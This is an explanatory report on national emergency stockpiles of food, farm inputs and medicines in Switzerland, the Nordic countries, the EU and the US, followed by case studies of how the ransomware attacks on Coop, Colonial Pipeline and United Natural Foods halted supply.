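The food stocks would feed the country for only about 61 days on their own, even though they hold three or four months' supply of each good, because the Swiss normally get much of their energy from meat, milk, potatoes and other foods that are not on the list. The stocks would last three or four months only if farms kept supplying the rest. The mix is still sensible, because cooking oil carries more than twice as much energy per kilogram as wheat, and officials can decide during the crisis whether people or animals should have the dual-purpose wheat. Some companies also hold voluntary extra stocks, including yeast to make the bread rise.

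### The first withdrawals, in autumn 2026

For decades nobody took anything out of the food and feed stocks. The government allowed feed withdrawals in 2018, when the Rhine was low, but supply recovered before companies withdrew any. In the summer of 2026, the Rhine and the Danube were too low for normal barge traffic, and drought had reduced the fodder growing on Swiss farms. From 1 September, companies could withdraw up to 20 percent of the protein feed, or about 16,000 tonnes, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss farmers draw on fodder reserves*. That implies a total of about 80,000 tonnes, so the stock seems to have shrunk since the 2024 list.

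The head of national economic supply can approve such a first step himself, but anything more requires an order from the economics minister. The minister gave one on 8 October, opening the entire feed stock from 15 October, according to the economics ministry's announcement, *Niedrigwasser belastet Lieferketten für Protein-Futtermittel* (WBF, 2026). Companies had by then withdrawn only 9.5 percent of the stock, less than half of what they were allowed. The minister acted before the shortage, which gave feed makers time to plan.

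The world had plenty of soya meal, but importers could not get it to Switzerland because the trains and lorries were full of goods that normally travel by barge. Switzerland therefore needed a reserve inside the country.

The two-month target assumes no imports at all. Withdrawals of 9.5 percent in a little over five weeks come to about 15 percent of normal monthly use, and at that rate a two-month stock would last about 13 months. But the feed mills, lorries and order systems all worked, and the stock only had to make up for missing barges. If the mills, lorries and order systems had failed too, farmers might have received less than they did, even with full warehouses.

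Fertiliser is shipped up the same rivers. Feitknecht, the head of the farm cooperative Fenaco, promised in an October interview that fertiliser would be available in 2027 despite low water and more expensive imports (Walthard, 2026, *Fenaco-Chef Feitknecht*). If he is wrong, the compulsory stock could cover a third of a season.

### Norway starts again

Norway stored grain from the 1950s until it closed its reserve in 2003, according to Food Manufacturing's *Norway Again Stockpiling Grain, Citing Pandemic, War, Climate Change*, or in 2005, according to Swissinfo. The governing parties promised a new grain reserve in their coalition agreement of October 2021, although news reports usually trace the reserve's return to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The invasion probably sped up the plan. The agriculture ministry commissioned a study on 10 March 2022, according to Landbruksdirektoratet's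 *Beredskapslagring av korn* (2023). The agriculture agency proposed a design in February 2023 and opened a tender that November.

In June 2024 the government signed contracts with four companies for 30,000 tonnes of wheat, to be put into storage in 2024 and 2025. The process took a little over two years from the commission to the contracts, partly because the companies used silos they already had. Sweden took eleven years from its defence decision to its first new grain stores. Fortune (2024) reports that the state owns the wheat, while the companies choose where to keep it and must hand it over if the state needs it. At least one contract, for 3,000 tonnes with Lantmännen's Norwegian milling business, runs for 25 years, which would make it harder for a later government to cancel than an item in the yearly budget.

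Norway aims to store 82,500 tonnes of grain by the end of the decade. World Grain's *Norway signs emergency grain stockpile deal* quotes the agriculture minister as saying this is "enough for three months consumption", which is accurate for grain. Felleskjøpet's *Prognose mai 2026* (2026), a forecast from a farmers' cooperative, projects that Norwegian mills will process about 320,000 tonnes of food grain in the 2025–26 season. At that rate, the full reserve would last 3.1 months and the first 30,000 tonnes just over one month.

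The three-month figure is misleading if read as a measure of total food supply. Divided among Norway's 5.6 million people over three months, 82,500 tonnes of grain provides about 560 kilocalories per person per day, less than a fifth of the Swedish wartime figure. Norway imports more than half of its food, so the rest would be hard to find. Finland holds about nine months of grain. Jan-Erik Eikeland, who runs Norgesmøllene, one of the four contractors, calls three months "a bit little" in an interview in *Har Norge nok mat i en krise?* (Berge, 2026). His company would earn money from a larger reserve, but the calorie figures support his view.

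The government expected the reserve to cost only 63 million kroner a year, about 11 kroner per inhabitant. Norgesmøllene and Lantmännen's subsidiary both run flour mills, so this wheat, unlike northern Sweden's, belongs to companies that can rotate and grind it. However, this arrangement makes both the grain and the milling depend on a handful of companies and their staff.

### Why inputs can matter more than food

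A tonne of wheat stored for two years is still only a tonne, but sown as seed it can produce about 30 tonnes, since a farmer sows roughly 200 kilograms per hectare and may harvest 6 tonnes. A tonne of nitrogen, contained in two to four tonnes of fertiliser, adds perhaps 15 tonnes of grain. A thousand litres of diesel is enough to plough, sow, spray and harvest about 11 hectares, which can yield over 60 tonnes. These are rough figures for good land, and they can't be added together because each assumes the farmer has the other inputs.

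A food reserve adds months of supply, while a reserve of seed and fertiliser keeps the next harvest from collapsing. People would notice the loss of these inputs only after a delay. If fertiliser stopped arriving in January, they would still be eating last year's grain until the summer, and by the time bread ran short it would be too late to fertilise that year's crop.

Some countries, such as Sweden, look safer than they are. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Sweden produces enough calories and protein for self-sufficiency, new report finds* (2026), the country can produce enough calories and protein for its own people, but infrastructure, energy, farm inputs, storage and logistics can all determine how a crisis goes.

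Events in 2026 gave some idea of how a shortage would start. The German agriculture ministry's harvest report, *Erntebericht 2026* (BMEL, 2026), attributes upheaval in energy markets, and especially in fertiliser markets, to the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Norwegian grain farmers had paid extremely high prices for fertiliser and fuel before the harvest, according to *Høye kostnader og usikkert vær* (Nordby and Laugen, 2026). In November, Jordbruksaktuellt reported that Swedish farmers had bought less fertiliser than usual for the spring of 2027, although it was available. If they never make up the difference, the harvest will be smaller.

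Seed is different because farmers can grow their own. A grain farmer can hold back a thirtieth of the crop and sow it next year. Vegetable seed is much harder to save. Carrots, onions and cabbages usually flower only in their second year, so a grower who started saving seed when imports stopped would wait about two years for it. *Matberedskap i Norge* (Aasdalen, 2026) reports that Norway imports 99.6 percent of its vegetable seed, mostly from the Netherlands, but is far better placed for grain and potatoes.

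Regine Andersen of the Fridtjof Nansen Institute, who wrote the study behind that article, argues that a seed reserve has to include the people and equipment to grow and distribute seed locally. She also recommends varieties that do well without fertiliser and pesticides, since these may run out at the same time. Norway's seed vault on Svalbard would be little help to farmers. It holds over a million samples from the world's gene banks, but a typical sample of 500 seeds would sow only about one square metre of wheat. Breeders can multiply the samples, but this takes years.

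Stored fertiliser protects one harvest, or perhaps two if farmers spread it thinly. After that, the country needs a factory or a foreign seller. If industry failed worldwide, yields would fall everywhere at once and there might be no seller. Seed and fertiliser cannot feed people before the harvest, so a country first needs enough food to last until then.

### What a stock of inputs is worth

*Values and costs of emergency stocks of agricultural inputs* (Gren and colleagues, 2026) estimates the value of such stocks, which few earlier studies had done because they mostly looked at costs. It compares five inputs: diesel, nitrogen fertiliser, seed, pesticides and protein feed. For each input, it assumes that a crisis halves the supply, as happened to Swedish imports of essential goods during the Second World War, and that a state stock replaces the missing half for one year.

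The method rests on what farmers would pay. Take nitrogen. Sweden normally uses about 184,000 tonnes a year at €1.31 per kilogram. From earlier research on how farmers react to price changes, the model assumes a straight-line relation between price and quantity:

price in € per kg = 5.68 − 0.024 × supply in thousand tonnes

With only 92,000 tonnes on the market, the price rises to about €3.45 a kilogram. If the state then releases its 92,000 tonnes, the price falls back to €1.31. The first kilogram released is worth €3.45 to farmers and the last €1.31, an average of €2.38, so the release is worth about €220 million. A year's storage costs €10 million, leaving a net value of about €210 million.

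Farmers always gain from a release, but sellers often lose. Without the stock, fertiliser dealers would sell half as much at more than two and a half times the price and take in about €317 million. With it, they would sell the normal amount for €241 million. Dealers would therefore have a motive to argue against a release, and they are often the same firms that store the goods and advise the government on shortages. The study proposes two remedies. The state can limit the release to 60 percent of the missing fertiliser, or half of the missing seed or feed, so that sellers lose nothing. Or it can sell somewhat more than that and compensate sellers from its own profit, which for fertiliser achieves €200 million of the full €211 million benefit.

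The storage costs come from interviews with people in the industry and include buildings, labour, waste and interest. The remaining figures below are in millions of euros.

| Input | Yearly storage cost, % of price | Farmers' gain | Sellers' gain | Net value, crisis after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years until net value is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel | 14 | 617 | not estimated | 593 | 403 | 265 | 17 |
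| Protein feed | 10 | 794 | −265 | 502 | 268 | 102 | 13 |
| Nitrogen fertiliser | 8 | 301 | −80 | 211 | 126 | 65 | 15 |
| Seed | 10 | 143 | −48 | 91 | 50 | 21 | 13 |
| Pesticides | 5 | 81 | 4 | 82 | 52 | 30 | 19 |

Diesel ranks first because farmers can hardly do without it, even though it costs the most to store relative to its price. The model places it in tanks on farms, which would also make it the least dependent of the five on outside systems, because a farmer can fill a tractor from a tank in the yard without permission, a lorry or a computer. Pesticides, by contrast, need a heated building to protect them from frost, and therefore electricity all winter.

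All five stocks together would cost €68 million a year. The Swedish government had proposed spending about €140 million a year on food security as a whole.

These values are uncertain because they depend heavily on how farmers respond to prices. The diesel stock is worth €1,210 million if that response is assumed to be 50 percent weaker, and €388 million if it is 50 percent stronger. The underlying data come from ordinary price swings, and nobody has observed how Swedish farmers respond to losing half their diesel. However, an earlier and more detailed model by the same group gave fairly close estimates, with halved supplies reducing profits by €600 million for diesel, €260 million for fertiliser and €100 million for pesticides.

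A more awkward problem is that the net value subtracts storage and interest but not the purchase price of the goods, which are gone once released. The fertiliser would cost the state about €120 million, and subtracting this would cut the net value of the nitrogen stock to about €90 million. With the same correction, all five stocks would still be worth having if the crisis came the next year, but they would stop paying for themselves several years sooner than the table shows.

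In other ways, the study understates the value of reserves. It counts only the profits of farmers and dealers, not the benefit of people having enough to eat. It assumes that only one input runs short at a time, although a farmer without diesel cannot spread fertiliser. It also leaves out what a cautious society would pay to be less exposed to shortages.

### Paying for a crisis that may not come

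The net values fall the longer the crisis takes to arrive, because the state pays for storage every year but benefits only once, and discounting shrinks that benefit the further off it is. At a 3 percent discount rate, a stock of seed or feed stops being worthwhile if the crisis is more than 13 years away. Without discounting, the limits extend by at most seven years.

Governments don't know when a crisis will come, but they can estimate how likely one must be to justify a reserve. In the model, the nitrogen stock costs €10 million a year and yields about €220 million in a crisis, so it breaks even if the chance of a crisis is about 4.5 percent a year, or once in 22 years. The other inputs break even at roughly once in 20 to once in 30 years. Counting the purchase price would change the break-even point for fertiliser to about once in ten years. For a once-in-a-century crisis, the fertiliser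 stock would have to yield €1 billion to break even, over four times the model's estimate.

Such a stock is therefore hard to justify if the only risk is lost farm income, but easy to justify if the risk is hunger. A failed harvest with no imports to replace it would cost Sweden far more than €1 billion, and governments say they are preparing for that case. Storage costs are small either way, so the decision depends more on whether one believes the rare crisis would be much worse than the one in the model.

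By the study's accounting, Sweden was right to sell its stocks of inputs in the 1990s, because no crisis has halved its supply of any of them since. But 15 years without use is not in itself a reason to sell a stock. The table adds up all the costs since the stock was built, and that money has already been spent. If the danger is as great in year 16 as it was in year 1, the case for keeping the goods one more year is just as strong.

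Gren and colleagues stress that timing matters and concede that it is hard to predict. Ideally a state would buy shortly before the crisis, but other buyers would be acting on the same warnings. Sweden's agriculture board is due to start buying fertiliser for its reserve after a year in which war disrupted the market and farmers in neighbouring Norway paid extreme prices.

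## Medicine and medical supply reserves

Few essential medicines allow much rationing, so r in the formula S / (1 − r − p) is often close to zero. A patient with half the usual insulin may die, while a farmer still harvests a crop with half the usual fertiliser. Medicine is also harder to store than grain or fuel.

One reason is the number of products. A grain reserve can consist of wheat alone, but the list of medicines that Finland will require companies and hospitals to store from January 2027 has 1,372 products, according to the *List of products to be stocked as obligatory storage* from Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency. Somebody has to track the sales, stock level and expiry date of every product, and a surplus of heart pills can't make up for a shortage of antibiotics.

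Expiry dates also limit how large a stock can be. In a warehouse that sells its oldest packs first, each pack waits about as many months as the stock has months of cover. If packs arrive with L months of shelf life left, and pharmacies want at least m months left when they buy them, this gives:

largest stock that can rotate = L − m months of cover

If an antibiotic reaches the importer with 16 months of shelf life left and pharmacies require at least six, the importer can rotate at most ten months of stock. If a competitor then takes half of the importer's sales, that stock will take 20 months to sell, and the last packs will expire in the warehouse.

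Many medicines depend on one or two factories for their active ingredient, often in China or India. When such a factory stops production, all the countries that buy from it run short at about the same time and cannot easily help one another.

### Insulin

Insulin is a hormone that lets the body use sugar from the blood. People with type 1 diabetes produce almost none, so they inject it every day. If they stop, the body burns fat instead and acids build up in the blood. This buildup can begin within a day, and without treatment it usually kills within days or weeks.

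Finland has the world's highest rate of new cases of type 1 diabetes, and about 50,000 Finns live with the disease. At 40 units of insulin a day each, they need 360 million units for six months, or 3,600 litres at the usual strength of 100 units per millilitre. Even with packaging, this would fit into a few cold rooms, so lack of space would not prevent Finland from storing it.

Manufacturers usually give unopened insulin a shelf life of two to three years in a refrigerator, at 2 to 8 °C. Once a patient has started a pen or vial, most types last about four weeks at room temperature. These limits are cautious. A 2023 review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence, found that unopened human insulin kept its strength for up to six months at 25 °C and two months at 37 °C. Most patients in rich countries now use modified insulins, for which there is less evidence. Still, a long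 power cut in Finland would probably not ruin the stock before patients had used it. Freezing destroys insulin, so an unheated warehouse in January could do more damage than a warm one in July.

Doctors could make the insulin stock last longer by reserving it for people with type 1 diabetes. Many people with type 2 diabetes also inject insulin, but most of them would survive much longer without it than people with type 1 would. If people with type 2 normally use half of the supply, a six-month stock would last type 1 patients twelve months. Once all the insulin is reserved for type 1 patients, this measure cannot extend the stock any further.

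Three companies, Novo Nordisk, Eli Lilly and Sanofi, make over 90 percent of the world's insulin. They produce it using genetically modified yeast or bacteria, then purify it. Several of their plants are in Denmark, Germany and France, so Finland's supply of insulin is more secure than its supply of many antibiotics as long as European trade continues.

The older method was to extract insulin from animal glands. During the Second World War, Eva Saxl, a diabetic refugee in Shanghai, and her husband Viktor made it from water buffalo pancreases and kept about 200 people alive. By older estimates, one patient needs the glands of about 70 pigs a year. Finland slaughters roughly 1.8 million pigs a year, enough to supply about 26,000 people, half of those who need insulin. The country would have far fewer pigs if farmers had to stop feeding them grain. Few chemists today have tried the method.

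### Finland's compulsory medicine stocks

Finland has required companies to store essential medicines since 1984, according to Ravela, Aaltonen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a national storage obligation for medicines prevent shortages?* The duty applies to manufacturers, importers, hospitals, health centres and the Finnish Institute for Health and Welfare, which stores a six-month supply of most vaccines. All the stocks must be in Finland. The table shows what companies must hold and the changes proposed in the Finnish Government's *Government proposal to Parliament for an Act amending the Act on Mandatory*, a 2026 draft that the government wants in force on 1 January 2027.

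| Medicines | Months of cover | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics and other antimicrobials | 10 | 8 for importers; HIV medicines join the list at 3 |
| Infusion and nutrition solutions | 10 | none |
| Medicines for diabetes, heart disease and high blood pressure; strong painkillers; anaesthetics | 6 | cholesterol medicines join the list |
| Medicines for asthma, epilepsy and psychiatric illness; blood thinners | 3 | mood stabilisers join the list |

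The cut for antibiotics is meant to make the reserve easier to rotate. The government says importers struggle to sell ten months of stock before it expires.

Companies calculate the next year's stock from their average monthly sales between March and August, as Fimea's *Notifying the obligatory storages* explains. An importer that sold 6,000 packs of a diabetes medicine in those six months must store another 6,000. Because the amounts are based on past sales, a medicine's stock lasts only half its official number of months if an epidemic doubles demand.

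The National Emergency Supply Fund pays companies interest on the money they have tied up in stock, at a reference rate plus two percentage points. In 2025 it paid about €5.4 million. By one estimate, companies hold about €170 million in medicines for retail sale under the law, so the payment came to roughly 3 percent of their value. That may not cover the companies' own interest costs, let alone warehouses, staff and expired packs. Public hospitals get nothing from the fund.

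Finland is a small market, so companies could refuse to sell a medicine there if storing it cost them too much. The duty to hold reserves would then cause the shortage it is meant to prevent. The government says it wants to balance security of supply against keeping the market attractive to companies, which limits how far it can raise the required stocks without paying more.

With Fimea's permission, a company may hold part of its required stock as the active substance or a half-finished product, but at least 20 percent must be finished medicine, according to Fimea's *Special arrangements for the fulfilment of storage obligation*. In a six-month stock, that minimum would last about five weeks. To turn the rest into medicine, a factory in Finland would need power, staff and packaging. Companies seem to make little use of such arrangements, since in 2025 Fimea issued only six decisions on alternative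 ways of meeting the storage obligation.

### A reserve in constant use

Finnish companies draw on their compulsory medicine stocks even in ordinary years. In 2025 Fimea, the Finnish medicines agency, granted 406 permits to let a stock fall below the required level, all but two because of temporary shortages. Most permits in recent years lasted less than three months. If the average was two months, about 70 products were below the required level at any given time, or 5 percent of the products that companies must stock.

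From 2021 to 2025, most permits allowed stocks to fall short by 21 to 50 percent, but in 2024 most allowed a shortfall of 81 to 100 percent, which means those stocks were nearly or completely empty.

The permits help patients, who get their medicine and may never notice that a factory abroad had stopped. They also keep the goods moving. But the medicines that are often short in normal times would probably be the hardest to buy in a general crisis, and the reserve is most likely to be low on those.

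The penalty for an unauthorised shortfall is also fairly weak. The supply agency once refused to pay a company anything because some of its stocks were far too small, but in 2018 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that the agency must judge each medicine separately and pay for the stocks the company had kept.

The government last updated the list of active substances in 2012. It expects a new list to cost the state about €30 million from 2027 to 2030 and to raise the value of the companies' stocks from €170 million to about €220 million. It had not yet found the money when it published the draft. Lääketeollisuus ry (2026), the drug industry's association, objects that officials have given few reasons for the additions, and wants the list to concentrate on critical, life-sustaining medicines that doctors actually use. SOSTE, an association of health and social organisations, asks in *Lääkkeiden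 saatavuus on turvattava myös poikkeustilanteissa* (2026) for special attention to medicines for long-term illnesses that have no easy substitute. The industry would save money from a shorter list, but its argument has some merit. Each extra product uses money and staff time that could go towards stocking more months of a medicine like insulin, which is life-sustaining, treats a long-term illness and has no easy substitute.

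### From the warehouse to the patient

Pharmacies have no duty to hold emergency stocks, as their association Apteekkariliitto (2026) points out. Patients who could not reach a pharmacy, or whose pharmacy got no deliveries, would depend on the medicine they had at home, which the refund rules keep to a small amount.

*Toimenpidealoite lääkityksen kotivarasta poikkeusoloissa* (Reijonen, 2026), a motion in the Finnish parliament, describes the refund rules for medicines. Patients who buy three months of a medicine get a refund on the next pack only when about two weeks' worth is left. Those who buy one month at a time can collect the next pack about five days early. If patients' collection days are spread evenly, those on monthly packs have between 5 and 35 days of medicine at home, and about one in six would run out within ten days of pharmacies closing. Among patients on three-month packs,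 nearly one in five would run out within 30 days.

The state could enlarge home supplies cheaply by paying once for an extra month of the most important medicines. Patients would use the oldest pack first, so the supply would rotate, and they could reach it without relying on a warehouse, a lorry or a minister's decision. Some medicines, such as opioids, are dangerous to keep in quantity, and not everyone has a reliable refrigerator. But for insulin and most heart and epilepsy medicines, a larger home supply may be more useful in the first weeks than the same number of packs in a secret store.

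### Sweden and its neighbours

Sweden's new storage duty, which starts in January 2027, applies to regions and municipalities, the public buyers of medicine. The government decides what they must store for the care they provide, and how much. Swedish officials now want companies to hold stocks as well, possibly because hospital stocks do little for people who collect their medicine from a pharmacy. In November 2026 the country's health and medicines authorities proposed a system much like Finland's, according to Apteekkari's *Ruotsi haluaa vahvistaa kriisivarautumista* (2026).

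Denmark has required companies to stock critical medicines since July 2024, but only enough for six weeks of expected sales. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Stockpiles of critical medicines* (2026) says the stocks should cover short disruptions and give the authorities time to act in longer ones. Norway requires the wholesalers that supply pharmacies to hold the stocks. Germany requires six months of stock under certain contracts for medicines whose patents have expired.

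Six weeks may be long enough to find another supplier when one factory closes, but it is too short if the other suppliers have stopped as well. A replacement factory has to obtain ingredients, make the medicine, test it and often get approval before it can supply any.

### The EU's Critical Medicines Act

On 25 November 2026 the European Parliament approved the Critical Medicines Act, a law to strengthen the production of essential treatments and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. The law also needs formal approval from the Council, which represents the national governments and had reached a provisional agreement with Parliament on 12 May. Euronews' *Can Europe fix its chronic medicine shortage?* (2026) discusses whether the law will be enough.

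Most of the law concerns production and buying. It allows EU funding for "strategic projects" that modernise European production of around 270 critical medicines and their ingredients, according to pharmaphorum's *EU agrees plan to tackle essential medicine shortages*. Public buyers of critical medicines will have to put resilience ahead of price, according to the Council of the EU's *Critical medicines act* (2026). Price is a large part of the problem, because years of buying from the cheapest bidder have encouraged manufacturers to concentrate production in a few low-cost plants.

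Under the law, a country that requires companies to hold contingency stocks must ensure that this does not harm supply elsewhere in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Critical Medicines Act*. Countries must also share data on stocks that they could pass on when another member asks for help through a voluntary scheme.

The concern that stockpiling leaves less medicine for other countries is reasonable mainly for large countries. A country that builds a six-month stock in one year has to buy 150 percent of its normal amount that year. For Finland, the extra half-year of medicine is about 0.6 percent of what the whole EU uses in a year, assuming equal use per person. For Germany it is about 9 percent, which other countries would notice if factories were already at full capacity. Once the stocks are full, they take nothing more from the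 market, so the harm comes mostly from filling them too fast. Governments could avoid this by agreeing on a schedule.

Voluntary help works best when only a few countries have shortages. In spring 2020 several European governments banned exports of protective equipment, even to one another. Finland's draft law would let the health ministry release compulsory stocks to help other countries, but only if this did not significantly endanger Finnish supply.

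A separate reform of EU drug law enters into force on 23 December, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). It lets each country require companies to supply enough medicine for its patients, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (2026). But this requirement does little to help when a company cannot obtain the ingredients.

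The EU's 2025 stockpiling strategy set up a network for governments to share information about their reserves and proposed adding to rescEU, the EU's common disaster reserve, but it created no comparable duty to hold stocks. Finland already hosts two rescEU reserves, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and another that also covers health emergencies.

### Finland's masks in 2020

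In March 2020, in response to the Covid-19 pandemic, Finnish officials opened the state's stores of protective equipment. Many of the masks were years past their expiry dates. Officials said most still worked, but some were unfit for use. Masks age even in a sealed box, because the elastic turns brittle and the filter slowly loses the electric charge that catches fine particles.

Health services expected their daily need to be about 500,000 surgical masks and 50,000 respirators, which filter air more thoroughly. With countries around the world buying at once, the supply agency placed orders worth about €10 million through two businesspeople with no record in medical supplies. The first delivery, enough for four or five days, arrived from China on 7 April with two million surgical masks and 230,000 respirators. Tests at VTT, the state research institute, showed that they did not meet hospital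 requirements, and the agency's head, Tomi Lounema, resigned that week.

The agency could have rotated its masks through hospitals, which use them all year, but it had left many in storage until they expired. The purchase failed because the agency, despite having skilled staff and plenty of money, had no tested supplier to call and had to choose sellers within days.

Afterwards the agency signed contracts with Finnish companies that began making masks that spring. In 2020 Parliament also changed the rules on releasing compulsory medicine stocks.

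### The American stockpile after 2009

During the 2009 flu pandemic, officials sent out about 85 million N95 respirators from the Strategic National Stockpile, the US government's reserve of medicines and medical equipment. These were most of the stockpile's N95s, and officials did not replace the bulk of them. In early 2020 the stockpile held about 12 million usable N95s and another 5 million that had expired. Officials estimated that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion in a year, or nearly 10 million a day, so the usable stock would have lasted little more than a day.

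Congress had paid for many of the original masks with special funds for a flu pandemic, and it never provided comparable money to replace them. Officials spent most of the regular budget on vaccines and drugs for threats such as anthrax and smallpox. This choice was defensible, since only the government will buy and store smallpox vaccine. Masks were cheap and plentiful in normal years, so officials expected to buy more when they needed them. But in 2020 other countries were also trying to buy masks, and China, which made much of the world's supply, kept many of its own.

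Aging did less harm to the stockpiles than the failure to refill them. When US government scientists tested nearly 4,000 respirators from several stockpiles, about 98 percent still filtered well enough.

In March 2020 Congress allowed up to $16 billion for the stockpile. By January 2022 the stockpile held more than 750 million N95 masks, and the government gave 400 million of them to the public. A 2021 law requires several federal departments to buy American-made protective equipment on contracts of at least two years, which gives factories some reason to stay open between emergencies. But the stockpile still depends on Congress to pay for the next refill, perhaps long after public concern about the last pandemic has faded.

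### How long medicines really last

Manufacturers guarantee a medicine only until its expiry date, but it may work for much longer. They have little reason to test it for ten years when they can sell a replacement after three.

The US Defense Department and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have tested stored medicines since 1986 under the Shelf Life Extension Program. Laboratory staff sample each production lot that is close to expiry. They measure how much active ingredient remains, look for harmful breakdown products and check whether tablets still dissolve properly. If the lot passes, the FDA gives it a new expiry date, and staff test it again later.

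In 2006 Lyon and colleagues published results for 3,005 lots of 122 medicines tested under the US Department of Defense's Shelf Life Extension Program. The FDA could extend the expiry dates of 88 percent of the lots by at least a year, and the average extension was 66 months. In 2016 the programme cost about $3.1 million and saved the department from replacing $2.1 billion worth of medicines.

Extending the shelf life of medicines makes a reserve that cannot rotate its stock cheaper to maintain. Suppose a state keeps €170 million worth of medicines that last three years. It has to spend about €57 million a year on replacements. If testing shows that the medicines stay usable for another 66 months, they last eight and a half years, and the yearly cost falls to €20 million. For the original €57 million a year, the state could keep almost three times as much.

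The results do not apply to all stored medicines, because the military keeps its stock in sealed packs at controlled temperatures and mostly submits for testing products that are likely to last and are expensive to replace. Batches of the same medicine differed in how long they lasted, so a good result for one does not prove that another is safe. Insulin and vaccines are much more fragile than tablets. Testing during a crisis would require a working laboratory, although officials could extend many expiry dates beforehand.

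Testing can extend the shelf life of stockpiled medicines, but it doesn't add doses. Once a stockpile runs out, patients depend on factories, which need customers in normal years to stay open. Many American companies that started making masks in 2020 closed or cut back within two years, when hospitals returned to cheaper imports. An insulin plant takes years to build, so a country with a six-month supply of insulin would have to restart an existing plant.

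## When goods are in stock but the computer systems fail

Supply can also stop while factories, warehouses and stocks are intact. This happened to a Swedish grocery chain and an American fuel pipeline in 2021, and to an American food distributor in 2025. Each case began with an intrusion into computer systems, and customers went without goods that were sitting in shops, tanks or warehouses.

### Coop, July 2021

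On Friday 2 July 2021, the tills stopped working in most of the roughly 800 shops of Coop, one of Sweden's largest grocery chains. The cause was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. The attackers had spread it through software from the American company Kaseya, without targeting Coop itself. According to BusinessLIVE's *Swedish chain closes 800 stores due to worldwide ransomware hit* (2021), Coop's supplier Visma Esscom used Kaseya's technology to manage servers and devices for Swedish businesses, and the attack disabled a tool for updating Coop's tills remotely.

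The Record's *Supermarket chain Coop closes 800 stores following Kaseya ransomware attack* cites a message in which Coop said only five shops were unaffected. The later annual report of Coop Nord, a regional cooperative within the chain, puts the number affected at just over 700. These shops lost their tills, self-scanning and scales, although they still had food, staff, electricity and customers.

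Cash was no help because it was locked in the registers, according to DW's *Ransomware attack* (2021). Staff could have used a cash box and a calculator, but a supermarket's till system stores the prices of thousands of products, and they could not weigh produce such as tomatoes without scales.

Most of the shops were still closed on Monday, although a few hundred had reopened by letting customers pay with their smartphones, SecurityWeek reported. On Tuesday about 550 were open and 250 closed, according to The Nomad Today. Coop had quickly extended its own payment app to more shops while hundreds of technicians worked in shifts to update the tills, according to bakenet.eu's *Coop Sweden*. The app ran on a computer system that the attack had not reached, but it still needed phones, a mobile network and banks.

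Coop Nord runs about 80 shops in Västerbotten, Västernorrland and Jämtland, three of the four northern counties where Sweden now stores wheat. Its shops stayed shut for two or three days. It claimed compensation from the supplier and raised the matter with its insurer, but did not say how much it had lost. Its sales that year were SEK 4.45 billion, or about SEK 12 million a day, so the closure affected at most SEK 37 million of sales, less than 1 percent of the annual total. The hardship was small because customers could go to rival chains such as ICA and Willys.

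The attack also disrupted the state railways and a pharmacy chain. Both shared software with Coop, so a planner would have been wrong to count the three as independent parts of the supply system.

### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel 5,500 miles from refineries on the Gulf of Mexico to New York Harbor. It supplies about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. In *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (2021), the company's then chief executive told Congress how the pipeline was shut down. Shortly before five in the morning on 7 May 2021, an employee found a ransom note on an office computer. The control centre ordered a shutdown, which staff began at about 5.55 and completed by 6.10.

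The attackers got in through an old remote-access account that required only a password. They encrypted systems on the office network, but investigators found no evidence that they had reached the separate network that controls the pipeline. Colonial stopped the fuel as a precaution. Blount told senators that even a 1 percent chance that the attackers had reached the control network would have justified the shutdown, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022).

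The pipeline restarted on the evening of Wednesday 12 May, after five and a half days. It normally carries about 100 million gallons (2.4 million barrels) a day, almost as much as all IEA members were supplying from their emergency stocks in May 2026, while the Strait of Hormuz was closed. The American oil reserve could have done little to help, because it holds crude and the East Coast needed a way to move refined fuel.

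One senator said nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of petrol. Drivers made the shortage worse by rushing to fill up. Blount said people had put petrol in garbage bags and fought in the queues.

Colonial's staff kept the pipeline under pressure so that it could restart faster, and sent people out to read the gauges. They drove more than 29,000 miles looking for physical damage, because at first nobody knew whether the attack was only digital. Within hours they were running some local lines manually.

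The operations team also discussed running the whole pipeline by hand, but concluded that repairing the essential office systems would be quicker. Many of the people who had once operated it manually had retired or were about to. "Fortunately, we still have that last bit of that generation," Blount said. The whole system had previously been down only for a couple of hours around the turn of the millennium, so staff had had little chance to practise restarting it.

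Colonial paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered 63.7 of them. The attackers' decryption key worked, but imperfectly. A month after the attack, the company was only just bringing seven finance systems back into use. The total cost also includes the repairs, Colonial's lost business and the losses of everyone who could not buy fuel.

### United Natural Foods, June 2025

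United Natural Foods (UNFI) delivers groceries to about 30,000 locations in North America and is the main distributor for the supermarket chain Whole Foods. It discovered an intruder in its network on 5 June 2025 and shut the whole network down late the next day, according to CyberScoop's *United Natural Foods fulfilling orders on ‘limited basis’ in wake of cyberattack*. Its 52 distribution centres, lorries and food were undamaged, but some shops ran out of bread and ice cream, as Claims Journal (2025) reported.

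UNFI says in its annual report that it uses software to send, receive and select orders and to load and route lorries. Without that software, workers may have a warehouse full of food but no list of what to put on each lorry.

UNFI staff worked long hours and found other ways to take orders and pick goods. By 13 June most of the distribution centres were shipping and receiving again, according to UNFI (2025). The main electronic ordering systems were back by 16 June, ten days after the shutdown, and the core systems by 26 June. In the meantime, some shops got supplies from other wholesalers.

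In *United Natural Foods, Inc. Special Call* (2025), the company's managers estimated lost sales of $350 million to $400 million and a pre-tax loss of $65 million to $75 million. Most of that loss was profit the company would have made on the lost sales. The rest included $20 million for manual work, spoilage and other added operating costs, and $5 million for outside experts. The company expected its insurance to cover the cost of recovery.

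UNFI normally sells about $87 million of goods a day, or $1.74 billion in the 20 days before its core systems returned. If it lost $350 million to $400 million of that, it still delivered, as a rough estimate, nearly four fifths of the normal value. The share must have been far lower in the first week and higher later, as systems came back.

The extra operating costs came to only about 1.5 cents for each dollar of food delivered, so a company could afford to work by hand for a long time. It is more likely to run out of rested staff than money.

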